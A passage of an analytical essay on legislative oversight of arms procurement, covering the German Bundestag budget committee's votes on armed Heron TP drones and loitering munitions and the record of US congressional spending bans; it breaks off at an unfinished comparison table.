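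The December sitting suggests that the committee can work quickly, perhaps too quickly. Members released about 60 per cent of the year's total in one day. Ten hours spent only on these 30 contracts would have allowed 20 minutes for each. The rapporteurs read the papers beforehand, so time in the room is a poor measure of their work, but they had to prepare all 30 contracts at once. One began a €21 billion programme of personal equipment for soldiers and civilian staff. Others were for various uncrewed systems, and a rapporteur with questions about their software would have had to find time for them among much larger purchases.

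In 2026 the ministry has sent contracts to the committee more slowly than it planned. In a summer paper, it forecast about 100 more submissions by the end of the year, on top of the 44 already approved. By early November, trade publications had counted 68 decisions and expected about 107 for the year. Members cannot vote on contracts they have not received, so most of the shortfall probably arose before contracts reached the committee, either inside the ministry or in its talks with suppliers.

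### Where the time goes

No German authority appears to publish figures that divide procurement time by stage. The government says the procurement office records late deliveries and cost increases for each contract and uses these records to pursue claims against suppliers. It also says the 2022 law noticeably helped, but not how many weeks it saved. A draft motion for the Bundestag called on the government to organise the office's data to allow a proper evaluation of the new law. The armaments reports that the coalition stopped in June 2025 might have helped fill the gap.

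The limited evidence mostly suggests that the ministry is responsible for delays. In 2024, 89 per cent of the procurement office's defence purchases were worth less than €443,000, so the committee's vote could not have delayed them. In their own reform plan, the conservatives defend the procurement office's staff and blame its structure, its procedures and the law. They attribute delays partly to steps being done strictly one after another when some could run at the same time. They also complain that there is no deadline for writing technical specifications, and that staff leave projects because staying too long harms their careers. In the defence ministry's *Entbürokratisierungs- und Modernisierungsagenda für den Geschäftsbereich des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung*, a plan with 153 measures, Defence Minister Boris Pistorius criticises slow processes and unnecessary formalities in his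 own department. According to the plan, Helmut Schmidt complained of a sluggish military bureaucracy when he was defence minister in 1969, twelve years before the budget committee introduced its rule.

Several of the largest recent delays also had little to do with the vote. Rheinmetall had expected to sign an order for about 1,800 Boxer armoured vehicles by the end of 2026 but now expects to sign in early 2027 because negotiations are continuing. The committee has not received the contract. Another Rheinmetall vehicle is at least 11 months behind schedule because of poor quality, according to internal documents described by Großwald. The company disputes this. Germany may have to wait until 2031 for American Tomahawk missiles, partly because it needs US export approval.

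The committee's calendar can cause some delay. It approved 16 submissions on 8 July 2026, its last sitting before the summer recess, and took up the next group on 23 September. A contract ready on 9 July could therefore have waited 11 weeks unless members held a special sitting. That delay is short compared with the time it takes to build a frigate, but it could matter a great deal for a drone that has to keep up with enemy jamming. Political disagreement can cause far longer delays, as when Germany spent years debating the armed Heron TP drone.

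In 2015 the GAO, the American federal audit agency, surveyed 24 weapons programmes about their most recent milestone, when senior officials decide whether a programme may move to its next stage. Programme staff had spent more than two years, on average, preparing the required information, which could cover up to 49 items. As many as 56 offices reviewed some of the documents. Officials considered only about half of the items highly valuable. Congress had written some of these requirements into law, so it was partly responsible for the burden, even though it was not voting on the programmes themselves.

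Those figures are more than ten years old, and Congress and the Pentagon have cut some of the paperwork since. But in June 2025 the GAO reported that major programmes still in development would take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. Waiting a few weeks for a vote would add little to that, but proportionally much more to a software purchase that the Pentagon could otherwise complete in two months.

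Congress causes the most obvious delays when it passes budgets late. The Pentagon begins planning a year's spending about two years in advance, so it may have to request money for software that nobody has written yet. If Congress then misses its deadline, a stopgap law usually keeps existing programmes going but bars the Pentagon from starting new ones. In autumn 2025 members could not agree even on a stopgap, and much of the government shut down for 43 days. A small drone company may run out of cash while it waits. To solve this, Congress would have to pass its budgets on time or let the Pentagon move more money between projects without asking, and the second option would weaken one of Congress's main controls. Less scrutiny of individual contracts would not solve the problem.

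### When delay is useful

Supporters of scrutiny reply that some delays are deliberate and worthwhile. In April 2026 the German budget committee paused a €262.67 million order for fuel containers because the price of each had risen by 105 per cent since 2021. It asked the ministry for evidence about competing offers. By late June, members had approved a purchase of fuel containers after a new tender. The pause delayed the army by about two months at most, though the published accounts do not show how much money it saved.

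The committee has also used its vote to slow the purchase of equipment with known faults. Faster delivery does not help an army if the equipment then stays in the workshop. In December 2025 the committee approved money for 200 more Puma infantry fighting vehicles on condition that the army showed the current version was free of earlier defects and ready for operations.

Germany's defence ministry has given time the highest priority in procurement since April 2023. The Bundesrechnungshof's *Bericht nach § 99 der Bundeshaushaltsordnung über den Handlungsbedarf bei der Bundeswehr* (2025), a report by the country's federal auditors, warns that this could increase waste just as the ministry suddenly has much more money to spend. In some cases the ministry had already bought more equipment than it needed. For one complex project, it had paid early for components without knowing whether they would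 work together. The ministry replied that it pursued only projects with a properly documented need. The auditors accepted that the threat made speed important, but wanted the ministry to balance time against cost and quality.

A rushed decision can do more damage with software because every copy may have the same fault. If a drone's software mistakes ambulances for military lorries, the army could install the error on thousands of aircraft overnight. A test that found the fault would be worth a three-month wait for most armies at peace. But if an army is under attack and its current drones no longer get through the enemy's jamming, the delay might lead to more deaths than the fault would.

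That trade-off is a reason to vary the length of scrutiny. Germany's procedure for equipment needed urgently on operations already allows at most 12 months from request to completion, and legislators could set a much shorter deadline for their own review. They could also let the army buy a small first batch at once and withhold the money for the rest until test results are available. Buying in batches suits drones because units can learn a lot from the first hundred, but it only works if the contract lets the state stop there without a heavy penalty.

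## Does the power to refuse change what is bought? Germany's drones

Germany has bought two kinds of armed drone under the 25-million-euro rule. Its politicians argued for a decade about missiles for the Heron TP, a reusable Israeli drone that a crew flies by remote control. Loitering munitions, which search for a target and destroy themselves in the attack, went from a first test purchase to an order for thousands in about ten months. The budget committee had to approve both purchases, so its vote alone cannot explain why one took so much longer.

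### A lease without missiles

German forces had flown unarmed Heron 1 drones over Afghanistan for two years when the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, called for armed ones in 2012. His successor, Ursula von der Leyen, took up the idea in 2014. According to *The Latecomer*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, she wanted to lease the Heron TP until Europe had developed its own drone. The Bundestag's defence committee held a public hearing on the legal and ethical questions that year.

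Both ministers were Christian Democrats (CDU), but from late 2013 their party governed with the Social Democrats (SPD), many of whom disliked the idea. In June 2017, three months before an election, the SPD refused to support a lease that would have prepared the drones for weapons. The two parties formed another government in 2018 and compromised in their coalition agreement that the Bundestag would decide on weapons only after a detailed assessment of international law, constitutional law and ethics.

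In June 2018, members approved a nine-year lease of five Heron TP drones without missiles. Airbus would provide and maintain the drones for €717 million. Germany would pay another €176 million to base them in Israel, because they did not yet have permission to fly in German airspace. This committed Germany to spending €893 million on drones that could carry weapons before it had decided whether to arm them.

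The compromise let SPD members support better reconnaissance without voting for air strikes. It also made a later refusal harder to defend, because critics could ask why the country was paying for an ability it did not use. RUSI raised the same question about the Eurodrone, the planned European successor.

### The vote that did not take place in 2020

Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, the third CDU defence minister to press for armed drones, reopened the issue in late 2019 after visiting German troops in Kunduz, Afghanistan. In 2020 her ministry held discussions under the slogan #DrohnenDebatte2020. The pandemic kept the audience away, and most speakers supported armed drones. That summer, at the SPD's request, the ministry published principles for their use. Crews would work from camps in the country where the drones were flying, and the Bundestag would have to approve each deployment. RUSI found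 the principles vague but thought they answered several of the critics' concerns.

Supporters argued mainly that armed drones would protect soldiers. Drone crews had watched attacks on German camps and patrols without being able to intervene. André Wüstner, who chairs the association of German soldiers, said at a hearing that they were "condemned to be observers", according to DW's *No armed drones for the German army — for now* (2020). The crews could call in fighter jets, but they lost valuable time waiting for them. Supporters also expected drones to kill fewer civilians than other weapons because they are more precise.

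Opponents disputed both points. They said the need was unclear because no German soldier had died from hostile action since 2014. American drones had killed many civilians in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia despite their precision. Opponents also feared that governments would go to war more easily if their pilots were safe, that allies would press Germany to join more dangerous missions, and that armed drones would be a first step towards autonomous weapons.

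Anja Dahlmann of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs thought the value of armed drones depended on the mission. She told DW that they could help against insurgents, but that a state with air defences would quickly shoot down such slow aircraft. She also thought five drones, possibly spread over several missions, were too few to make much difference. On her account, the argument from protection was reasonable for a patrol in Mali but much weaker for the defence of Germany.

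By autumn the SPD seemed ready to agree. Its defence spokesman, Fritz Felgentreu, had asked for the submission on the missiles, and the leader of its parliamentary group supported him. Then party members rebelled. Some signed an open letter, and two state party conferences voted against armed drones. The party's co-leader, Norbert Walter-Borjans, warned that the line between defending soldiers and "killing with a joystick" was thin. He said the Bundestag had not debated the matter enough. Tobias Lindner, a Green who opposed the missiles, replied that everyone had heard the arguments and the SPD had to choose a side.

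The budget committee never voted on the purchase because Olaf Scholz, the SPD's finance minister and candidate for chancellor, did not send it the submission. The SPD stopped the purchase without any of its members having to vote no, so a count of the committee's refusals would leave out its best-known case.

The plan to buy missiles for the drones failed even though parties that supported armed drones held well over half the seats in the Bundestag. These were the CDU, its Bavarian sister party the CSU, the business-friendly FDP and the far-right AfD. But to use that majority, the CDU would have had to defy its coalition partner, the SPD, and rely on the AfD, with which the other parties refuse to work. The SPD did not oppose every drone that could carry weapons, as it had just approved a 2021 budget with money for the Eurodrone.

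### Missiles in 2022 and again in 2026

The SPD won the 2021 election and formed a government with the Greens and the FDP. In November 2021 the three parties agreed to allow armed drones to protect soldiers abroad, which the Greens had opposed a year earlier. Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Scholz, by then chancellor, said that Germany would press ahead with the armed Heron.

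In April 2022 the budget and defence committees approved 140 missiles for about €152 million. Sixty were for training, which left 80 for operations, or 16 per drone. Under the accompanying rules, the Bundestag would have to authorise armed flights separately for each area of operation and set their legal limits. Crews would have to be in the area where the drone was flying, and targeted killings were prohibited.

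The type of missile is secret. Its operator can reportedly watch the target through the missile's camera and call off the attack until shortly before impact. Critics feared that such precision would tempt commanders to use it in towns.

More than four years later, it is still unclear whether the drones are in service with weapons. In 2025 the air force blamed the military situation in Israel for a delay in introducing the armed version (Wall, *Luftwaffe Sees Delay In Introducing Armed Heron TP*). When the drone flew at the Berlin air show in June 2026, Jennings (2026) still described it as a surveillance and reconnaissance aircraft (*ILA 2026*).

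On 4 November 2026 the committee approved more weapons for the Heron TP. CPM Defence Network wrote in a photo caption that the drone should from now on also be usable with weapons, which suggests that armed flights were still only planned. There appears to be no public confirmation that a German Heron TP has flown armed in service, although the air force might not announce such a flight, given the secrecy around the missile.

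The public could hardly have followed that decision, although party conferences had debated the first missiles in 2020. Before the sitting, CPM Defence Network's *Bundeswehr* (2026) listed the seven submissions on the agenda. None mentioned a drone, and one was a supplementary purchase of "PAYLOAD 1", with no further details. The outlet's report the next day accounted for the other six items, so "PAYLOAD 1" was almost certainly the Heron TP's weapons.

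The purpose of the missiles had changed too. Germany left Afghanistan in 2021 and Mali in 2023, so the patrols the drones were meant to protect have ended. The defence ministry now says that armed Heron TPs will help deter attacks on NATO and defend the alliance. Dahlmann had thought slow drones would be of little use in that kind of war. They might still be useful at sea or well behind the front, but the committee bought more missiles for a task where the case for the drone had always been weaker.

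### From trials to an order in ten months

Members of parliament were early supporters of buying loitering munitions. Calibre Defence (2025) noted that the budget committee had itself "ordered" such a purchase for 2025. That April, the German armed forces bought drones for testing from two young German companies, Helsing and Stark Defence.

Helsing's HX-2 weighs 12 kilograms and takes off from a catapult. Stark's Virtus is larger, takes off vertically and carries a five-kilogram warhead. According to Defense News (2026), such a drone flies to the general area and circles while software analyses its sensor data, then proposes targets to a remote operator. If the operator agrees, the drone locks on to the target and tries to ram it. The drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person really does approve each attack.

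The drones had mixed results. According to DroneXL (2026), a website that covers the drone industry, all 17 of the HX-2's test flights in the German trials of October 2025 succeeded. The Virtus missed its target in all four of its attempts that month in trials with British and German forces. But the HX-2 had trouble in Ukraine, where an official briefing reportedly put its hit rate at 36 per cent under Russian jamming. Helsing denied this. Both HX-2 figures could be right, because a successful test flight is not the same as a hit in combat.

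The HX-2s that Ukraine tested also lacked the AI components that were supposed to let them fly without a pilot, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the German anti-militarist group IMI (2026). If this is correct, some of the combat evidence available to the German parliament came from drones without the software that distinguishes the HX-2 from other drones. The German armed forces have modified both models, so the version Germany ordered also differs from the one Ukraine tested.

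On 25 February 2026 the committee approved first orders worth €268 million for each company. The agenda for that day, the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 30. Sitzung* (2026), had 25 items. It listed the two drone contracts among six large defence contracts and named neither manufacturer.

### When the ministry needs another vote

The ministry had proposed two framework contracts with a combined ceiling of about €4.3 billion. The committee limited each company to €1 billion.

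| Company | Proposed ceiling | Committee's limit | First order | Left within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsing | €1.46 billion | €1 billion | €268 million | €732 million |
| Stark | €2.86 billion | €1 billion | €268 million | €732 million |
| Both | €4.32 billion | €2 billion | €536 million | €1,464 million |

Members cut the combined ceiling by 54 per cent. Stark lost 65 per cent of its possible orders and Helsing lost 32 per cent. Defense News reports that options could add €1 billion to each first order, but most accounts treat €1 billion as the total for each company, including the first order.

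Accounts also differ on when the ministry must ask the committee again. Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) reports that only call-offs above €1 billion per company need a new vote. Tassev's *Frische Milliarden für Rheinmetall* (2026), in the left-wing newspaper junge Welt, reports the same rule. DroneXL instead applies the ceiling to the two companies together, at €2 billion.

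Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*, however, reports that the committee must approve each call-off. A news agency report in StratPost's *German MPs Approve €540M Drone Buy* could support either version, since it mentions the limit and an instruction to the ministry to report back before parliament approves further purchases.

The first version is more likely. If members had to approve every order, they could stop the orders at any point and would have little need for a ceiling. According to DroneXL, they also justified the ceiling by the risk of "billions in de facto budget commitments", which would have worried them less if they expected to vote on each order. So the ministry can probably spend another €732 million with each company, as long as it reports to the committee, before it needs a new vote.

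Members might still see some of those orders, as they do under certain other frameworks. At the same February sitting, they considered the first order under a framework for thermal imaging devices as a separate contract. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 21. und 22. Sitzung* lists another such order, for 115 of a possible 400 field kitchens. Whether members will see the later drone orders depends on whether they already approved them along with the frameworks. The €1 billion ceiling suggests that they approved orders up to that amount.

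Großwald puts the first orders at 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 Virtus drones, which works out at about €63,000 and €123,000 each, though these averages may include ground equipment and training. At the same prices, the money left under the ceiling would buy roughly 11,700 more HX-2s and 6,000 more Virtus drones. The ceiling therefore lets the ministry buy in large quantities for some time, while protecting members from a commitment more than twice as large.

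### Rheinmetall's contract

Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms company, missed the first round because it had no working drone to show in the trials. It successfully demonstrated its FV-014 in February 2026, and Schwarz promised it the same spending plan as the other two.

The ministry asked for approval at the end of March. Tassev cites a report by the magazine Spiegel that members had not yet been told the price or the number of drones. On the same day, Reuters, citing a finance ministry submission, reported that the first order would be worth about €300 million and the whole framework about €2.4 billion. Both reports could be true, since the submission may have reached members after they spoke to Spiegel, or it may have given them the total cost without the number of drones or the price of each.

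The committee approved the framework on 15 April. DefenseMirror's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army's Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* (2026) reports that Rheinmetall is to supply about 2,500 drones at roughly €120,000 each. Shephard's *Bundeswehr launches loitering munition spending spree with $2.16 billion unassigned* (2026) says the company has since signed the contract and will begin deliveries in the first half of 2027.

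The public had received little information in February either, when AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026) reported an order for an "unspecified number" of drones. Members need the number to compare prices. They could then ask, for instance, why the Virtus, which had missed every target in the October trials, cost about twice as much as the HX-2. A larger warhead might justify the difference, but the ministry would have to explain it.

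It is also unclear whether the €1 billion limit applies to Rheinmetall. Tassev writes that it apparently does, while DefenseMirror describes a framework of almost €2.4 billion and does not mention a limit below that. The ministry could order drones worth up to €3 billion from the three companies without a new vote if the limit applies, or about €4.4 billion if it does not. The higher figure is slightly more than the total that members had cut in February.

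### What members examined

Members examined cost and also guarded against drones that did not work. Defense News reports that the contracts let the government withdraw if a manufacturer fails its qualification tests. The ministry must also report on progress. Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026) describes another clause meant to keep the technology current for years.

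These safeguards mattered more than usual because the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, had skipped the normal development and test cycles to save time. Soldiers would train with the drones while testing continued. The committee had to approve the purchase before it could know whether the German versions worked.

Some of that evidence is now available. hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026) reports that the Virtus passed the "Hot Strike" trials in late August and the HX-2 in mid-November. hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026) reports that the armed forces apparently expect at least 25 per cent of the drones to hit their targets in combat. At that rate the army would need four drones for each hit, costing about €250,000 with the HX-2 and €490,000 with the Virtus. That may still be cheap for destroying a tank,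 but members cannot tell from a hit rate where the drones that missed came down, or whether the software had proposed the wrong vehicle.

Before the vote, much of the public argument was about Peter Thiel, a part-owner of Stark and an American investor who co-founded Palantir and supports President Trump. Jeanne Dillschneider, a Green member, complained that the government could not explain how much influence he had at Stark. The ministry told members in a confidential report that he held a passive minority stake, and Stark put it at less than 10 per cent with no special voting rights. Pistorius and Schwarz accepted Stark's written commitment that Thiel had no insight into its operations. According to DroneXL, the members' resolution did not mention him.

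There is much less evidence that members examined how the software chooses targets, and none of the publicly reported conditions deals with it. Tobias Pflüger, a former member of the Bundestag for the Left party, complained in his article for IMI that the debate was about whether the drones worked, whereas ethical rules for using armed drones had been central in 2020 and 2021. He is a committed opponent of these weapons, and he wrote shortly before the vote, so he could not know what members would ask in committee. The sitting was private, and they may have asked about targeting there.

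Legislators had good reason to ask whether a drone breaks off or continues on its own when jamming cuts its radio link, and how many drones one person may control. Rheinmetall says that its operator always takes part in the decision, but also that one operator can control several drones at once and that software identifies and ranks the targets. An operator judging proposals from six drones at the same time may have only seconds for each.

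The Heron TP came with public rules on its use in 2022, although its crew flies it and aims the missile. The loitering munitions apparently came with none, although software does more of the flying and aiming. The difference is partly due to where the army will use them. The rules for the Heron TP depend on the Bundestag voting on each mission abroad. The first loitering munitions will go to a German brigade in Lithuania, and Germany does not treat its presence there as an armed mission that needs such a vote. Supporters can also argue that the brigade would use them against an invading army, where the law of war already applies and a soldier still approves each target. That argument is reasonable while a drone has a working radio link, but less so if it loses the link.

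The committee set similar conditions in July 2026, when it approved four frigates for €6.3 billion. Großwald reports that the committee asked for quarterly reports, cost controls and a fixed date for the first delivery. Members seem to have treated the drones much as they treat ships, paying close attention to money and progress.

### When other European countries armed their drones

Britain, France, Italy and the Netherlands all chose the Reaper, an American drone similar in purpose to the Heron TP. None of their parliaments had to approve the weapons contract in the way the German committee did.

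| Country | Decision to arm | Parliament's role |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Armed its Reapers in Afghanistan in 2008 | No vote on the weapons |
| France | Minister announced it in September 2017; first strike in December 2019 | A Senate committee had recommended it that May |
| Italy | Sought US permission from about 2011; put money in its defence plan in 2021 | Parliament received the plan |
| Germany | April 2022 | Budget committee approved the contract |
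| Netherlands | June 2023 | Ministry informed the lower house, which could debate the decision |

Germany decided to arm its drones 14 years after Britain and almost five years after France, but only a year after Italy and a year before the Netherlands. Italy had to wait until 2015 for American approval, and its governments then postponed the decision for several more years. The Dutch ordered their Reapers without weapons in 2018, as Germany had done with its Heron TPs. So two countries without a contract vote like Germany's took about as long or longer to decide.

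Whether a country was fighting abroad seems to explain the differences better than its parliament's powers do. Britain bought Reapers for a war its troops were already fighting, and France had flown unarmed Reapers over the Sahel for more than three years when it decided to arm them. Commanders in both countries wanted to use armed drones at once. Five countries are too few to prove the explanation, and they also differed in their drones, suppliers and budgets.

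The British case also shows how Germany's rules on use could prevent strikes that parliament has not authorised. In August 2015 a British Reaper killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria. The House of Commons had voted against military action there in 2013 and did not authorise strikes until December 2015. The government argued that it had acted in self-defence, and a parliamentary committee could examine the decision only afterwards. Under the German rules of 2022, the Bundestag would have to authorise armed flights in an area before the first strike.

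### How much of the delay came from the veto

Ten years passed between de Maizière's call for armed drones and the approval of the missiles. The SPD stopped the government from going ahead twice in that time, from June 2017 to June 2018 and from December 2020 to April 2022. The delays total 28 months, a little under a quarter of the decade.

This is only a rough measure of the effect of the committee's power to refuse. It may be too low, because the ministry had reason to hold back a submission it expected to fail. It may also be too high, because Germany spent about half of the first delay electing and forming a new government. More than four years have passed since April 2022, and the air force may still not have put the approved missiles into service. The committee did not cause this wait, which is longer than both delays combined.

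The SPD could stop the missiles in 2020 because it belonged to the government and held the finance ministry. The Greens and the Left party also opposed them but were in opposition and could not block the purchase. Coalition politics was therefore the main cause of the delay, but the committee's role under the 25-million-euro rule made it easier, because the SPD only had to withhold a document. Without the rule, the CDU defence minister might have signed the contract once the budget contained the money, and the SPD would then have had to threaten the coalition over a purchase of about €150 million.

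Public opinion influenced the decision mainly through the SPD. RUSI describes the German public as critical of armed drones and largely pacifist, and the party faced an election in September 2021. Its members' objections changed its leaders' position within weeks, even though the ministry had already met several of their demands.

The new coalition agreed in principle to arm the Heron TP in November 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the war cannot explain that decision. It probably made the vote the following April easier. The war influenced the purchase of loitering munitions much more, because Ukraine had shown what such drones could do and Germany wanted them for a brigade near Russia. In 2026 the SPD was again in government with the CDU and could again block the purchase. This time it wanted the drones, so it used the vote to prevent the ministry from placing about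 €2.3 billion of possible further orders until members had seen the results of the first ones.

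## Do bans on spending hold? The record of the US Congress

Germany's budget committee can block a contract by not voting on it. No committee of the US Congress has that legal power, so members who want to stop a weapon usually have to get both houses to pass a law cutting off its funding. Presidents and the Pentagon have mostly obeyed such laws when a breach would have been easy to see. The laws have been easier to get around when the work was secret and could continue under another name, as work on AI software often can.

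### How a ban works

The US Constitution allows officials to take money from the Treasury only as a law provides. A spending ban forbids using that money for a particular purpose, normally with the words "none of the funds". For example, the House Appropriations Committee's (2026) June draft of the 2027 defence appropriations would forbid the Pentagon to develop, buy or deploy "nuclear armed interceptors of a missile defense system".

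An official who signs a contract for a banned purpose breaks the Antideficiency Act, a law against spending money that Congress has not granted. The agency must report the breach to the president and Congress. A deliberate breach is a crime that carries up to two years in prison, although no court appears ever to have convicted anyone of it. In practice, bans depend on the lawyers and finance staff who clear payments and do not want to sign off on illegal ones.

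How far a ban reaches depends on its wording. The clause on nuclear-armed interceptors covers only money "in this Act". Another clause in the same draft bars fitting the F-35 with a different engine using money from "this or any other Act", so the Pentagon could not pay for the work from an older budget. Bans in a yearly appropriation also normally expire with it, so Congress has to repeat them in the next one to keep them in force.

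With software, it also matters whether the clause forbids buying it or using it. A ban on buying a model would not stop staff from using one they already had or one that the supplier gave away, and in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to federal agencies for $1. A ban on spending money to use the model would stop them, because their salaries are public money.

Congress often uses a milder restriction, withholding money until it receives a report or certification. Under the House draft, the navy could not sign a contract for the first of a planned class of battleships until its secretary certified that the ship's weapons were mature enough. The Pentagon could not sign multiyear contracts for certain cheap missiles until it certified that it had completed their operational tests. The Senate's version of the 2027 NDAA restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives,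 according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). These clauses give members information and some leverage, but once the document arrives, the Pentagon can usually spend the money even if members dislike its contents.

A president can also decide that a matter is too urgent to wait. In 2014 the Obama administration released five Taliban prisoners from Guantánamo Bay in exchange for Bowe Bergdahl, a captured American soldier. The law forbade the Pentagon to spend money on such a transfer unless it gave Congress 30 days' notice, which the Pentagon did not do. The GAO found that the Pentagon had broken both the ban and the Antideficiency Act by spending $988,400. The administration disagreed, and nobody faced charges. Congress still restricts these transfers, and the House draft for 2027 has a similar clause.

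### Why committees cannot refuse a contract

In 1974 an immigration judge allowed Jagdish Rai Chadha, a Kenyan-born student whose visa had expired, to stay in the United States. The House of Representatives overruled that decision the following year with a resolution, using a power that immigration law gave to either house. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the House could not do this. Congress can change people's legal rights or duties only by passing a bill through both houses and sending it to the president, who can veto it.

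Because a whole house of Congress cannot overrule the government alone, one of its committees cannot either. Congress can require the Pentagon to notify a committee of a drone contract and wait 30 days, but it cannot make the contract depend on the committee's consent. To stop the purchase, members would have to pass a law within those 30 days, probably over the president's veto.

Congress has nevertheless written hundreds of committee vetoes into law since 1983. The House draft for 2027 contains one about who commands the Pacific Fleet. It would let the Pentagon change the arrangement 30 days after notifying Congress "unless an objection is received" from either chamber's appropriations committee. The president could probably ignore an objection, but the Pentagon needs those committees' goodwill every year.

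A 1984 dispute over the space agency NASA shows why agencies comply with committee vetoes that have no legal force. President Ronald Reagan declared that he would not be bound by clauses that required committee approval before NASA exceeded certain spending limits. The House committee responded by proposing to remove NASA's permission to exceed them at all. NASA preferred the veto to a fixed limit, so its head, James Beggs, offered to keep asking for approval informally.

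The Pentagon has a similar arrangement for moving money between programmes. The House draft would let it transfer up to $3 billion between accounts, but only for unforeseen and more important needs, and never for something Congress has refused. The law requires it to notify Congress. By custom, it also asks the two armed services and two appropriations committees before making large changes or starting new programmes, and usually waits for all four to agree.

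This comes closest to the German vote, but it applies to budget changes, not contracts. If the Pentagon already has money for drones, it can sign a $40 million contract without asking the committees, but if it has to take the money from a tank programme, they may be able to stop it.

The committees can block a transfer only while the Pentagon respects the custom of seeking their approval. In March 2019 the Pentagon told them that it was moving $1 billion to help build President Trump's wall on the Mexican border. The Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee refused his approval, and the Pentagon moved the money anyway. It transferred $2.5 billion for the wall that year. Opponents sued, arguing that the money could not be transferred because Congress had already refused it. The Supreme Court voted five to four to let the work continue, finding that the groups that sued probably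 had no right to enforce the transfer rules.

### Safeguard, 1969 to 1976

Safeguard was a system of large radars and nuclear-armed interceptors, meant to shoot down Soviet missiles before they could destroy American missiles in their underground silos. President Richard Nixon announced it in March 1969, and opponents tried to use that year's defence authorisation bill to stop it.

On 6 August 1969 the Senate voted on an amendment from Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican, that would have barred spending on Safeguard but allowed research on other missile defences. The senators split 50 to 50, which was enough to defeat the amendment, and the vice president also voted against it. A second amendment, which would have allowed research on Safeguard but no deployment, lost 49 to 51. Safeguard's opponents tried again in August 1970 and lost 47 to 52.

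Nixon went ahead with construction in North Dakota and Montana. His supporters argued that the programme gave the Soviet Union a reason to negotiate, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that limited each to two missile defence sites. They lowered the limit to one in 1974. If one senator had changed sides in 1969, the United States would have saved several billion dollars, but it might have had less to offer in those talks. No one can know whether the Soviet Union would have signed anyway.

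The army finished the North Dakota site and declared it fully operational on 1 October 1975. The next day the House voted to close it, and the Senate agreed in November. The final appropriation let the army keep a long-range radar running and shut down the rest, and the shutdown began in February 1976. The army had little reason to resist. The treaty allowed only 100 interceptors, Soviet missiles now carried several warheads each, and the Pentagon was reportedly planning to close the site that summer in any case.

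Ten years later the United States still had no working defence against long-range missiles, though it had resumed large-scale research under the Strategic Defense Initiative, which Reagan announced in 1983. In 2004, after leaving the treaty, it put new interceptors without nuclear warheads into service. The closure lasted nearly three decades, although much of that was due to the treaty.

### Anti-satellite tests, 1985 to 1988

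In the early 1980s the US Air Force developed a missile that an F-15 fighter could launch at a satellite. Congress first allowed tests against a target in space only if President Reagan certified, among other things, that he was trying in good faith to negotiate limits on such weapons. He did so in August 1985, and on 13 September an F-15 destroyed an ageing American science satellite.

The House had already voted for a stricter ban, but the Senate had resisted it. In December 1985 the two chambers agreed on a clause that covered money provided by any act. It forbade tests of the weapon "against an object in space" until the president certified that the Soviet Union had carried out such a test after 3 October. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1983, so the ban would last until it resumed.

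The air force obeyed, and never fired at the two target balloons it had put into orbit days before the ban took effect. In 1986 it twice launched the missile towards stars, using their infrared light to test the sensor without breaking the law. Congress renewed the ban, and the administration kept asking it to relent. In early 1988, with costs rising and the defence budget under pressure, the Pentagon cancelled the missile. Congress then let the ban lapse.

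This is better evidence for spending bans than Safeguard is, because the government obeyed while it still wanted to run the tests. In 1995, ten years after the original ban, the United States had no dedicated anti-satellite weapon in service. But the clause covered only one weapon. Congress separately barred the army from firing a powerful laser at objects in space, and after that ban expired, the army tested the laser on a satellite in 1997. In 2008 the navy destroyed a failing satellite with a modified missile defence interceptor, so the country had acquired much of the same ability through a programme the ban never covered.

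### Total Information Awareness, 2003

Total Information Awareness was a research programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It aimed to find signs of terrorist plots by searching many databases at once, possibly including records of travel, purchases and phone calls. John Poindexter, who ran the office in charge, had been Reagan's national security adviser during the scandal over secret aid to rebels in Nicaragua, and this hurt the programme's reputation.

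In January 2003 the Senate adopted an amendment by Ron Wyden, a Democrat, without opposition. The final version cut off the programme's money unless the Pentagon, the attorney general and the director of central intelligence sent Congress a report explaining the programme within 90 days, or the president certified that stopping it would endanger national security. It also required Congress's permission before anyone used the system on Americans. The report arrived in May, so the money continued. By then the Pentagon had renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness.

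The report did not satisfy members. That summer, Poindexter's office caused an outcry with a separate plan for a market in which traders could bet on events such as terrorist attacks. Congress put a full ban into the 2004 defence appropriations. The House passed the final bill by 407 to 15 and the Senate by 95 to 0, though these were votes on the whole defence budget. DARPA closed the office.

The sentence that imposed the ban also exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism. These tools were described in a secret annex and funded from the intelligence budget. The agencies could use them only for military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence work wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens.

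In February 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the programme's main parts had moved to a research group based at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The system that tied the search tools together was now code-named Basketball. The other part, which helped analysts work out what terrorists might do next, became Topsail. Some of the same contractors kept working on them.

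The agencies did not simply ignore Congress, because the members who wrote the exception knew that some of the work would continue, and the exception allowed lawful foreign intelligence programmes. Most other members and nearly all voters could not read the annex, so they could not tell how much of the work the ban had stopped. In 2013, ten years after the ban, Edward Snowden revealed the collection of Americans' telephone records. That collection had separate origins, so it does not prove that Total Information Awareness survived, but it shows that the ban had not settled the larger question of mass data analysis.

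### Why some bans worked better

The three programmes differed in ways that seem to explain much of the result.

| | Safeguard | Anti-satellite missile | Total Information Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
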